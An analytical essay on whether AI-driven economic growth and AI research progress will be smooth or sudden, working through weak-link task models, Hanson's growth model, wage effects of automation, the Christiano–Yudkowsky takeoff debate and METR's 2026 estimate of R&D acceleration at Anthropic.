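However good machines become at cognitive work, output can't rise by more than 78 per cent until they take over other tasks as well or the remaining tasks improve. The gap between 19 and 78 per cent, by contrast, lasts only until people and capital have moved. Closing it multiplies output by 1.5 whatever the value of σ, because the inputs to the remaining tasks increase by that factor. This part of the gain arrives gradually even if machine ability jumps overnight. It adds about 4 per cent a year to growth if the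 move takes ten years, and about 1.4 per cent a year if it takes thirty.

On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage gains are equal steps, the jump accounts for a share of exactly σ of the eventual gain from infinite productivity, and the climb accounts for the rest. At σ = 0.3, 30 per cent of the gain is immediate, and at σ = 0.75, 75 per cent is. A higher σ therefore makes the eventual gain larger and more of it sudden.

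The full 78 per cent gain may take a long time to arrive, if it ever does. An accountant who retrains as an electrician will not immediately be as good as people who have done the job for years. If only half of the freed inputs are put to equally productive use, the gain is 49 per cent. The remaining tasks also require vans, workshops and machinery, which the cognitive workers do not bring with them, so firms would have to invest before those tasks could grow by half.

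Some weak links can't use extra people. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. If these account for 5 per cent of costs and machines become infinitely productive at everything else, output rises 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. It would rise 72-fold if the freed inputs could become land or natural resources. Because they can't, the softening is permanent rather than temporary.

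### How large is σ?

Estimates of AI's effect on the economy vary widely. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2 per cent to American output over ten years with arguments for world growth of more than 30 per cent a year. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to the importance economists give to weak links.

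Direct evidence on σ is limited, so Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Gechert and colleagues favour an average of 0.3 in their review, while Young finds 0.4 to 0.5 and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these, because firms also hand more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes labour and capital look easier to substitute than tasks are.

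Even within this range, the gain in output depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their main value in January 2026 and 0.3 in March, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that a later version used 0.2. At these values, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by 50, 19 and 11 per cent respectively. Conversable Economist describes a calculation in Jones's published essay in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19 per cent. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2, but at 0.5 output would double.

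Jones and Tonetti also point to the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, although computing power grew enormously. If σ were above one, people would have bought so much more computing as it became cheaper that its share would have risen.

This supports a σ below one but doesn't show how far below. At σ = 0.3, a hundredfold fall in the price of computing would cut its share of income to about a twenty-fifth of its original level if people kept using it for the same tasks. The actual share has fallen by less than a third since its peak. People must have found many new uses for computers, and we can't separate the effect of those uses from the effect of σ using the income share.

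The estimates may also be a poor guide to a sudden jump, because they come from decades in which machines improved fairly gradually, and the calculation applies them to an infinite change. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that the elasticity may not be a stable feature of the economy. *GATE* (2025), which presents Epoch AI's model of automation, also uses a single constant for how well human and AI labour substitute for each other, but acknowledges that the real pattern is probably much richer and will change over time.

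Two models explain why the ease of replacing labour with AI might not be constant. In *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026), it depends on scale, because training an AI system for a task has a fixed cost, which makes AI more attractive to firms that do a lot of that task. *Workflows and Automation* considers groups of tasks in which doing one makes workers better at the others. When machines can do only a few tasks in such a group, people may keep doing them to stay good at the rest, so output barely changes. Automating the remaining tasks then brings a larger gain than automating the first few did.

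### The case for a higher σ

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Barnett argues that σ between remote work and other work is probably high. Barnett bases this on the Covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly did many in-person tasks online. Automating all remote work doubles the size of the economy in the most conservative scenario and increases it more than tenfold in one that Barnett considers more likely.

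The two sides agree more about the mechanism than about σ. At a pessimistic σ of 0.5, Barnett's approach gives 1.5-fold to 3-fold growth in output, depending on how far workers move to other tasks. At the same value, the formula for a third of costs gives 1.5-fold growth before workers move and 2.25-fold growth after. The very large gains come from optimistic values of σ, as high as 10.

But the pandemic may be better evidence for a large s than for a high σ. A doctor who sees a patient by video is doing the same task in a different way. In the task model, this suggests that machines could take over more tasks than one might expect, which would raise s. It doesn't show that a patient who needs an operation would accept more diagnoses instead.

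A high σ might also fall as AI spreads. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* divides the economy into two kinds of firm that combine remote and other work differently. The overall σ is a weighted average across them. The weights shift as remote work becomes abundant, so σ can start far above one and end below it. For example, online lessons might largely replace classroom teaching, while architects' software might not replace bricklayers. Once schools have all the online lessons they want, further growth depends more on the building firms, where substitution is hard.

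AI could also raise σ, and if σ reached one, the ceiling on output would disappear. Coey doubts that numbers fitted to the last forty years will stay fixed as AI advances. Coey's examples concern research, but the same doubt applies to σ. A builder who is short of bricklayers can switch to factory-made walls if somebody designs a house that uses them, and AI might make such redesigns much quicker. Inventors would also have a strong incentive to work on whatever limits output.

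Coey also objects that Jones and Tonetti assume either a person or a machine does each task, whereas people may do the remaining tasks together with machines. A jump in machine ability would then also improve these weak links. If AI advice made everyone in the non-cognitive tasks 20 per cent more productive, the immediate gain from infinite cognitive ability would be 43 per cent instead of 19. Unless those workers already had good advice, technologies that complement human labour would enlarge the jump in output rather than soften it, as they usually would.

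Bayesian Investor argues that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects robots to be able to do general labour by around the end of this decade, and thinks any later weak links will mostly be things like energy.

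This is mainly a disagreement about s. Robots that did most physical work would move the economy down the first table, from the row for cognitive work towards the rows for 90 and 99 per cent. But σ would matter even more in those rows. At 90 per cent, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the immediate gain from 2.7-fold to tenfold. σ stops limiting output only when machines can supply everything, including whatever replaces labour as the weak link.

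### Goods that don't exist yet

Jones and Tonetti also deliberately leave new kinds of goods out of the task model. When σ is below one, each additional essential task is another weak link, so inventing new tasks could easily reduce output. They instead treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti explored a version in which people value a greater variety of goods, but left it for future research because it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

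New goods might add a lot of value without adding much to measured output. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that economists can predict little from theory alone about how full automation would affect growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of total output. Real GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in each good, weighted by how much people spend on it. If machines make today's goods almost free and people spend their money on new ones, even a huge increase in the quantity of the old goods adds little to real GDP growth. When a good first appears, statisticians also have no earlier price to compare with, so the figures miss much of its benefit.

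Trammell (2026) continues this argument in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. According to Anson Ho's summary, technology could in principle accelerate by many orders of magnitude while real GDP growth hardly changed. The gap between a technology's benefits and its effect on GDP may matter most in health. A pill that cured dementia and sold for a few dollars would be worth an enormous amount to patients and their families, but it might appear in measured output mainly as lower spending on care.

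## Does automating tasks one at a time keep growth smooth to the end?

The whole economy gains suddenly only if machines take over many tasks at about the same time. If they take over one task this month and another the next, each change is small relative to total output, so an economy could automate most of its work without a jump. A jump may still come at the end, because automating the last human tasks removes the last weak links.

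### Machines that can do any job

The economist Robin Hanson presented an early model of this process in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), later revised as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In the simplest version of the model, the economy uses human labour, ordinary computers and other capital, such as factories and training. Until machine intelligence becomes cheap enough to buy, computers only help workers. After that, machines can do every human job equally well.

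Steady growth in this model follows

growth = (a + hn + mc) / (1 − k − m).

Here a is the yearly improvement in general technology (1 per cent), n is population growth (1.5 per cent) and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35 per cent, which halves their price every two years). The weights h, m and k show how much human labour, computers and other capital each contribute to output. Hanson sets k at 0.5.

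Before machine intelligence, h is 0.25 and m is 0.02, so output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, machines do the human work too, so m rises to 0.27 and h falls to zero. Output then grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months. The economy no longer depends on a slowly growing human workforce, because firms can build as many machine workers as they want at a falling price.

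On the day machine workers become worth buying, firms don't have any yet, so the growth rate jumps but output doesn't. After one year at the new rate, though, output would be more than nine years ahead of its old trend, so the annual figures would soon show something close to a ten-year discontinuity.

Some jobs may stay human because customers value being served by a person. Hanson calculates that if these jobs keep a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. The table applies the formula to other weights, and each row gives the economy's growth rate if automation stopped at that weight.

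| Weight of human labour | Yearly growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 0.20 | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 0.15 | 14% | 4.9 years |
| 0.10 | 21% | 3.2 years |
| 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| 0 | 45% | 18 months |

Growth rises steeply, but it doesn't jump suddenly at the end. When people still do a fifth of their original work, the economy already grows at more than two-thirds of its final rate.

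This result depends on technology improving at a fixed pace. In another version of the model, technology improves as firms gain experience from producing more. Reducing the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 in that version cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and growth keeps accelerating. Machines would reach that point after taking over only about 4 per cent of human work, long before the last task. But the numbers Hanson chose to reproduce ordinary growth put the economy very close to this threshold from the start. The result therefore shows that feedback from production to technology can undo the smoothing, but it is a poor guide to when that would happen.

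Hanson defended such high growth rates partly by citing an earlier projection from long-run trends. Its median estimate was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which did not happen.

### A range of jobs

Computers become able to do some jobs sooner than others, so Hanson's more realistic version has a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs in which people have the smallest advantage, and they take over more of the range as they get cheaper. The weights in the growth formula then shift gradually, so the economy passes through the rows of the table instead of jumping from the first to the last.

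A gradual shift can still be quick. In Hanson's example, people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the range as in the job a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of the jobs to doing three-quarters of them in four years.

Machines take over the higher job only once wages triple relative to the cost of a machine. Meanwhile, people crowd into a third as many jobs, and their pay as a share of output falls to a third of its former level. Output per person must therefore rise about ninefold relative to the cost of a machine. In four years, machines become four times cheaper and output per person multiplies by about 2.2, for a combined rise of about 8.8 times, which is almost enough. Wages end up about a quarter lower (2.2/3 = 0.73)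 even though output per person has more than doubled.

The change is slower when people's advantage varies more between jobs. If it varied a hundredfold between those two jobs instead of threefold, the change would take about ten years at the same rates.

Hanson's example would be a slow takeoff by Paul Christiano's test, because output doubles within four years and even the final growth rate of 45 per cent is too low to double it in a single year. But a range of jobs doesn't necessarily make the overall change smaller. Hanson finds that the moving border can slow growth early in the transition and speed it up late, so the contrast between before and after may be even greater than in the simple version.

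The range of jobs does more to smooth wages. In the simple version, wages rise with output per person until machine workers appear, then fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. With a range of jobs, wages can keep rising while machines do only a small part of the work, then fall later. If there is no limit to how much better people are at the hardest jobs, wages might never fall.

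### Switching when costs are equal

A firm that can choose freely will automate a task once a machine does it as cheaply as a person. Jones and Tonetti prove that if wages, machine prices and abilities all change smoothly, this switch adds nothing to output.

Suppose a clerk processes an invoice for $3. A machine could do it for $3.75, and its cost falls by 20 per cent a year. After one year the machine also costs $3, so the firm switches but saves nothing at first. The machine's cost then falls to $2.40 a year later and $1.92 the year after that. All of the firm's savings come after the switch, because the machine improves faster than the clerk.

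Automation can therefore be the main source of growth without causing any jumps. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if it had given no new tasks to machines after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did.

The proof fails if the first machine a firm can use for a task is already cheaper than people. Suppose no machine can process invoices until the third year, when one arrives that does it for $1.92. The firm's cost falls from $3 to $1.92 at once, a saving of 36 per cent. This can happen when a machine gains the last skill it needs, or when a regulator permits a machine that has been cheaper than people for years. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that productivity can jump at the switch if automation isn't smooth, but in their simulations machines improve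 smoothly at every task, which rules out such jumps.

Tools that complement human labour make the sudden change in economic value smaller. If software had already helped the clerk cut the cost of an invoice to $2.20, the new machine would reduce that cost by only 13 per cent.

A leap in one task also has little effect on the whole economy. If a task makes up 1 per cent of all costs and a machine suddenly halves its cost, total output rises by about half a per cent. A hundred such leaps spread over fifty years would look like ordinary growth. But if one new AI model caused leaps across a third of the economy's work in the same month, output would rise at once by the 14 per cent calculated earlier.

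*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines can't do a task at all until it is automated, and then do it as well as people. At the starting point of the simulations, a machine costs about a ninth as much as a person for the same work, so automating one more per cent of all tasks immediately raises output by about 2.2 per cent. Output still climbs smoothly because tasks are automated one after another. Growth can therefore stay smooth even if machines and people don't cost the same when each task is automated, provided that automation is spread out over time.

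### The last few tasks

Jones and Tonetti use their model to simulate the future. In the model, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. The extra output pays for more research, but weak links slow this loop.

In one simulation, AI continues the past pattern of American business, in which machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Growth rises only gradually, from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been with constant growth, which puts it about six years ahead of trend after forty years.

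In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, outpacing people by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

The two simulations differ in speed, but in both, long-run growth depends on the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti try three possibilities. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people always keep 3 per cent of the tasks, growth eventually slows to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth still explodes in the computer simulation, but in the past-pattern simulation it rises very slowly towards 19 per cent a year.

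If past patterns continue, these three futures will look the same for the next 75 years, even though they include both explosive growth and stagnation. Smooth growth today is therefore little evidence that growth will stay smooth.

A simplified calculation shows why the last tasks matter so much. Suppose that machines already do unlimited amounts of everything they can do, and people do the remaining tenth of tasks. Output then depends only on how thinly people have to spread themselves. If u is the share of tasks left to people, output is proportional to

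(1/u)^(1/(1 − σ)).

With σ at 0.3, halving the human share of tasks multiplies output by 2.7, whether the share falls from 10 to 5 per cent or from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The table compares two ways of automating the last tenth of tasks. Each year, machines take over one percentage point of all tasks in the first case and a tenth of the tasks people still do in the second.

| Year | Growth if machines take one point of all tasks a year | Growth if machines take a tenth of the remaining tasks a year |
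|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 25% | 16% |
| 6 | 38% | 16% |
| 8 | 78% | 16% |
| 9 | 169% | 16% |
| 10 | no limit | 16% |

Machines automate tasks one at a time in both columns, but growth stays smooth only when automation slows as tasks run out. At a constant pace, automating each task raises output more than automating the one before, because people can concentrate on fewer remaining tasks that limit output.

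History looks more like the second pattern. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks in American business each year since 1950. In the simplified calculation, that pace would give steady growth of about 2.4 per cent a year.

Income cannot become infinite, because land or energy would limit output first. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply to their model, growth eventually stops even though automation continues.

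Human-only jobs affect growth very differently in Hanson's model and in Jones and Tonetti's, mainly because of σ. In Hanson's model σ is one, so jobs with a weight of 0.05 keep that weight however scarce human labour becomes, and the economy grows by 31 per cent a year. In Jones and Tonetti's model, human tasks take up a growing share of spending as machines make everything else abundant, so even 3 per cent of tasks can hold growth down to half a per cent a year. A few tasks that stay human forever would prevent a growth explosion if σ is well below one, but would only slow it down if σ is close to one.

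Jones and Tonetti's dates are also uncertain. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their projection of income in 2060 has also changed, from 19 per cent above trend in the January 2026 version of the paper to 13 per cent in the March version and 15 per cent in the figures Jones showed in May. These revisions are small compared with the disagreement over how AI will differ from earlier machines.

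### Wages can fall before the last task goes

Wages can change abruptly even when output grows smoothly. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are higher than the cost of renting a machine because some tasks still need a person. As machines take over more tasks, people crowd into the rest. Eventually there are more people than those tasks require, and some go back to work that machines also do. Everyone's wage then falls to the cost of renting a machine for the same work.

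When this happens depends on the amount of capital. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks and 4.6 units of capital for every unit of labour. If the amount of capital never changed, people would stop being scarce once machines could do 4.6/5.6, or 82 per cent, of tasks. The table follows from their equations, with both starting values set to 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wages |
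|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 |

Automating the last 18 per cent of tasks adds nothing to output here, because there are already plenty of people to do them. A human task is a weak link only if machines are abundant compared with the people who do it. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines become abundant because they improve and investment continues for decades.

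In practice, firms would respond to automation by investing more, which makes people scarce again and raises wages. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and the growth of capital, and simulate four outcomes:

- If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both keep rising, with growth of about 2 per cent a year.
- If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. Steady growth afterwards is 18 per cent a year.
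- If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, when capital has caught up.

Once machines can do everything, wages collapse no matter how much people save. Society could prevent this by reserving enough work for people, such as that of priests and judges.

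Wages can also fall suddenly while output keeps rising. In an example with ten units of capital per unit of labour and a σ of 0.2, wages climb faster and faster until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent before machines can do 91 per cent.

### How quickly will the last tasks go?

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Assuming AI can do them all by 2100, he put the chance of this taking less than three months at 10 per cent, less than a year at 25 per cent, less than three years at 50 per cent and less than ten years at 80 per cent.

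These figures came from a model in which AI improves continuously. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as AI able to do a fifth of them. Davidson expected effective computing to grow at least fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase would take a little under six years at the lower rate and two years at the higher.

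Davidson expected adoption to take longer, with AI use spreading from 20 per cent to more than 95 per cent of tasks in about ten years if developers could make AI reliably do what people want. These estimates are no longer current. At the time, Davidson thought AI could not readily do even 1 per cent of the economy's tasks.

Even a ten-year transition is far faster than automation has been historically. If machines took over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, they would need about 140 years to go from doing 20 per cent of tasks to doing 95 per cent. The comparison is rough, because Davidson counted only cognitive tasks, while Jones and Tonetti also count physical ones.

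Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that the long tail of slow tasks is a feature of older automation. Earlier machines each did one job, so engineers had to automate the remaining tasks separately. McCluskey thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this. McCluskey expects general-purpose robots to arrive around 2030 and help raise economic growth to at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario in May 2026 had growth of 13 per cent.

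McCluskey's evidence is stronger for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. AI systems can complete increasingly long computer tasks, but McCluskey has to argue that the same pattern will carry over to robots, which still need better hardware. If one general-purpose robot could do most of the remaining physical tasks, they would be automated together instead of one at a time, and the historical pace of automation would be a poor guide to the future.

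*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives some support to both sides. In its model, machines learn from the data that work produces, and data from one task can help to automate others, so automation can spread from task to task across the economy. But the data may flow mostly back into a small core of sectors that machines already dominate, leaving the rest to automate slowly. Automation can therefore be rapid at first and still take a long time to reach almost every task.

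Coey suggests another reason Jones and Tonetti's model may predict change that is too slow. The model treats AI as a better version of ordinary capital, but AI might be closer to a new supply of digital workers, which firms could increase by investing in it directly. Growth would then depend less on the slowly growing human workforce.

McCluskey believes that with his assumptions, Jones's model would produce much the same forecast as his own, but he does not run it. For a rough check, we can assume that machines can do everything by 2030 and use Jones and Tonetti's values for capital (2.5 years of output), investment (a fifth of output) and depreciation (5 per cent of capital a year). With no human tasks left, output grows at the rate at which machines improve plus the rate at which the stock of machines grows.

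If machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, output grows by 13 per cent in 2030 and 27 per cent by 2040, which is close to McCluskey's forecast. If they improve only as fast as in American business as a whole, it grows by 7 per cent in 2030 and 11 per cent by 2040. McCluskey's forecast therefore seems to depend on early full automation, plus either rapidly improving machines or much more investment. Even then, growth takes years to build up after the last human task is automated, because the machines still have to be built.

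## Does the smoothing survive when AI speeds up AI research?

Robots take years to build, but a better program can run on existing computers within days. Automation could therefore accelerate itself fastest in AI research. AI tools help researchers build better AI sooner, and that AI then helps them more with the next system. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors without people.

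AI that speeds up AI research could undo the softening effect of tools in two ways. The pace of research might jump once AI no longer needs human researchers. Or the pace might rise smoothly, but so steeply that people elsewhere have no time to use the tools developed along the way.

### Overtaking the researchers

In his published exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano predicted that AI would at some point make people and AI together twice as good at advancing AI. AI might double the pace again six months later, and once more three months after that. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, just as cultural evolution overtook biological evolution when it became as fast. He saw no reason for this to wait until AI could double its ability in ten seconds.

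A simple growth equation shows what he had in mind. Let P be total progress, measured in years of work by human researchers alone. People add 1 to P each year and AI adds y, so

dP/dt = 1 + y.

Suppose AI's contribution, y, doubles with every unit of progress. Research speeds up as AI improves, so each doubling of y takes less time than the last. AI's share of all progress, y/(1 + y), doubles every calendar year under this equation. The table starts when that share is 1 per cent.

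| AI's share of progress | Pace of research (people alone = 1) | Time until the pace has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 1.11 | 3.3 years |
| 25% | 1.33 | 2 years |
| 50% | 2 | 1 year |
| 75% | 4 | 5 months |
| 90% | 10 | 8 weeks |
| 99% | 100 | 5 days |

The pace rises from 2 to 4 in seven months and from 4 to 8 in less than three, close to Christiano's figures. It rises continuously and has already doubled a year before people stop mattering, but nearly all of the change comes in that last year. The equation eventually gives an infinite pace, which is impossible, so some factor it leaves out would have to limit the pace.

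Tools still soften a jump when AI speeds up AI research, but they also make the change come sooner. Suppose a laboratory couldn't use AI in its research until AI could contribute nine times as much as its people. The people would need 9.8 years to build such a system, and the pace of research would rise tenfold on the day it started work. With tools, the pace would rise gradually and reach the same level after 6.5 years.

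Even without tools, the pace of AI progress jumps on the day of the handover, but AI ability does not. Output likewise doesn't jump when machine workers first appear in Hanson's model. Still, if the pace stayed at ten times the old one, AI ability would be nine years ahead of its old trend after a year.

### The nuclear pile

Christiano had argued that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear pile, a simple reactor in which each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. He pointed out that a pile behaves very differently when each neutron leads to an average of 1.001 new neutrons than when it leads to 0.999. He granted that a pile just short of the threshold of 1 had existed before the first one that crossed it, but only an hour earlier.

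Suppose a source adds one neutron to the pile in every generation. At a factor of 0.999, the number of neutrons levels off at 1,000. At 1.001, it grows without limit and is above 21 million after 10,000 generations. After the first 1,000 generations, however, the pile has about 630 neutrons at the lower factor and 1,720 at the higher one, less than a threefold difference. A tiny change in the factor can therefore determine whether the number levels off or keeps growing without causing a sudden jump.

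Growth compounds quickly in a nuclear pile because each generation of neutrons lasts only a fraction of a second. If a generation of AI models took six months, a factor of 1.001 would mean growth of 0.2 per cent a year. The example therefore shows that self-improvement can have a threshold, but not that crossing it brings rapid change.

AI research has its own threshold because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling its ability doubles the speed of research, and each doubling takes d times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes d/2 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if d is below 2 and slows down if d is above 2. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

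| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before (d) | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 weeks | 3.8 years |
| 1.9 | 8 months | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2.1 | 19 months | 12.6 years |
| 3 | 38 years | 113 years |

Yudkowsky is right that the two sides of the threshold lead to very different futures. In the equation, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years at 1.9, while progress keeps slowing down at 2.1. But for the first decade, someone living through it would struggle to tell the two apart. A fast takeoff requires research to be well past the threshold, as in the row for 1.5, where all the doublings fit into four years.

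Both calculations assume that AI's contribution rises smoothly as the technology improves, and Yudkowsky rejected this too. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of humans' brain technology but far less than a tenth of their effect on the world, so a small change in design must sometimes produce a much more widely capable mind. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can. If one new idea raised y from 0.1 to 10, the pace would jump tenfold, however well researchers had been using the earlier tools.

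Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could measure when AI had become as fast as human researchers, or even how fast the field was moving. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve when spending stays the same.

### Anthropic's pace in 2026

Five years later, METR tried to measure the pace inside Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They examined test scores for released and unreleased models and data on computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure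 were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence is an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. The tests mostly have clear right answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work.

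Part of the measured acceleration could also have happened earlier than it appears. Epoch AI found a two to three times faster trend for reasoning models, which began around when developers started using more computing to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them. If that change came halfway through METR's baseline period, the baseline would average a slow phase and a fast one. The later pace would then look 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as the baseline, even if progress hadn't sped up since the change. This could explain the low end of METR's range, but not all of its central estimate.

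METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

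Doubling the pace of progress changes the growth rate, and after a year it puts ability one year ahead of its earlier trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity. Observers with less information could still mistake the change for a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. When the unreleased models are included, the record looks like a shift to faster progress.

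Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, and the company seems to have approached it without any obvious event to mark the crossing. In the public version of a report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic admitted in the private version that the true factor might be above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen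 from current ones.

### Weak links in research

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and more to train the final model. If the supply of computing power limits progress, making researchers much faster may speed up progress only slightly. Doubling the overall pace of progress would then require AI to make researchers far more than twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through this inference from METR's estimate. AI improves through better software and more training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and only software has sped up, software must be improving three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments. If these matter equally and σ is one, the labour must have sped up ninefold (3² = 9).

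Cotra estimates that labour initially increased fourfold to ninefold, a range that reflects uncertainty about how much software progress has sped up. The increase must be larger now, because faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner, and Cotra settles on roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher does ten days of work every day. This is worth much more than a team ten times as large, because people in large teams get in each other's way.

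Cotra's choice of σ = 1 matters a great deal. The table repeats the calculation with σ = 0.5, where labour and experiments combine in a harmonic mean, and with some lower estimates of the overall pace. It assumes that AI causes all the acceleration and that computing for experiments stays on its earlier path.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of software progress | Speed-up in labour needed if σ = 1 | If σ = 0.5 |
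|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6-fold | 4-fold |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2-fold | 9-fold |
| 2 | 3 | 9-fold | impossible |

With σ at 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could only double software progress, which would multiply the overall pace by 1.5. METR's central estimate is therefore some evidence against a bottleneck that tight, unless AI also helps researchers learn more from each experiment or Anthropic has shifted computing power towards experiments. But the low end of METR's range is consistent with either value of σ. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

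The same parameter determines what happens when AI research no longer requires human researchers. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, people will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Because these gains would come from software, the time needed to build chip factories wouldn't slow them down.

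Suppose the handover raises research labour to 1,000 times what people could supply unaided. Without earlier tools, software progress would become 32 times as fast if σ were one, but only twice as fast if σ were 0.5. If tools had already made researchers ten times as productive, the handover would make software progress another ten times as fast if σ were one, but only about 10 per cent faster if σ were 0.5. With those tools in place, the handover would still cause a large jump in the pace of research only if extra labour could make up for scarce experiments, and in that case the tools would already have more than tripled the pace.

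People can also be a weak link. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude, the company's AI model, was writing much more of the code, and that staff have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. It also argues that choosing what to work on may slow progress less than it appears to, because most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude can increasingly do. Big new ideas like the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart.

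### Tools or a handover?

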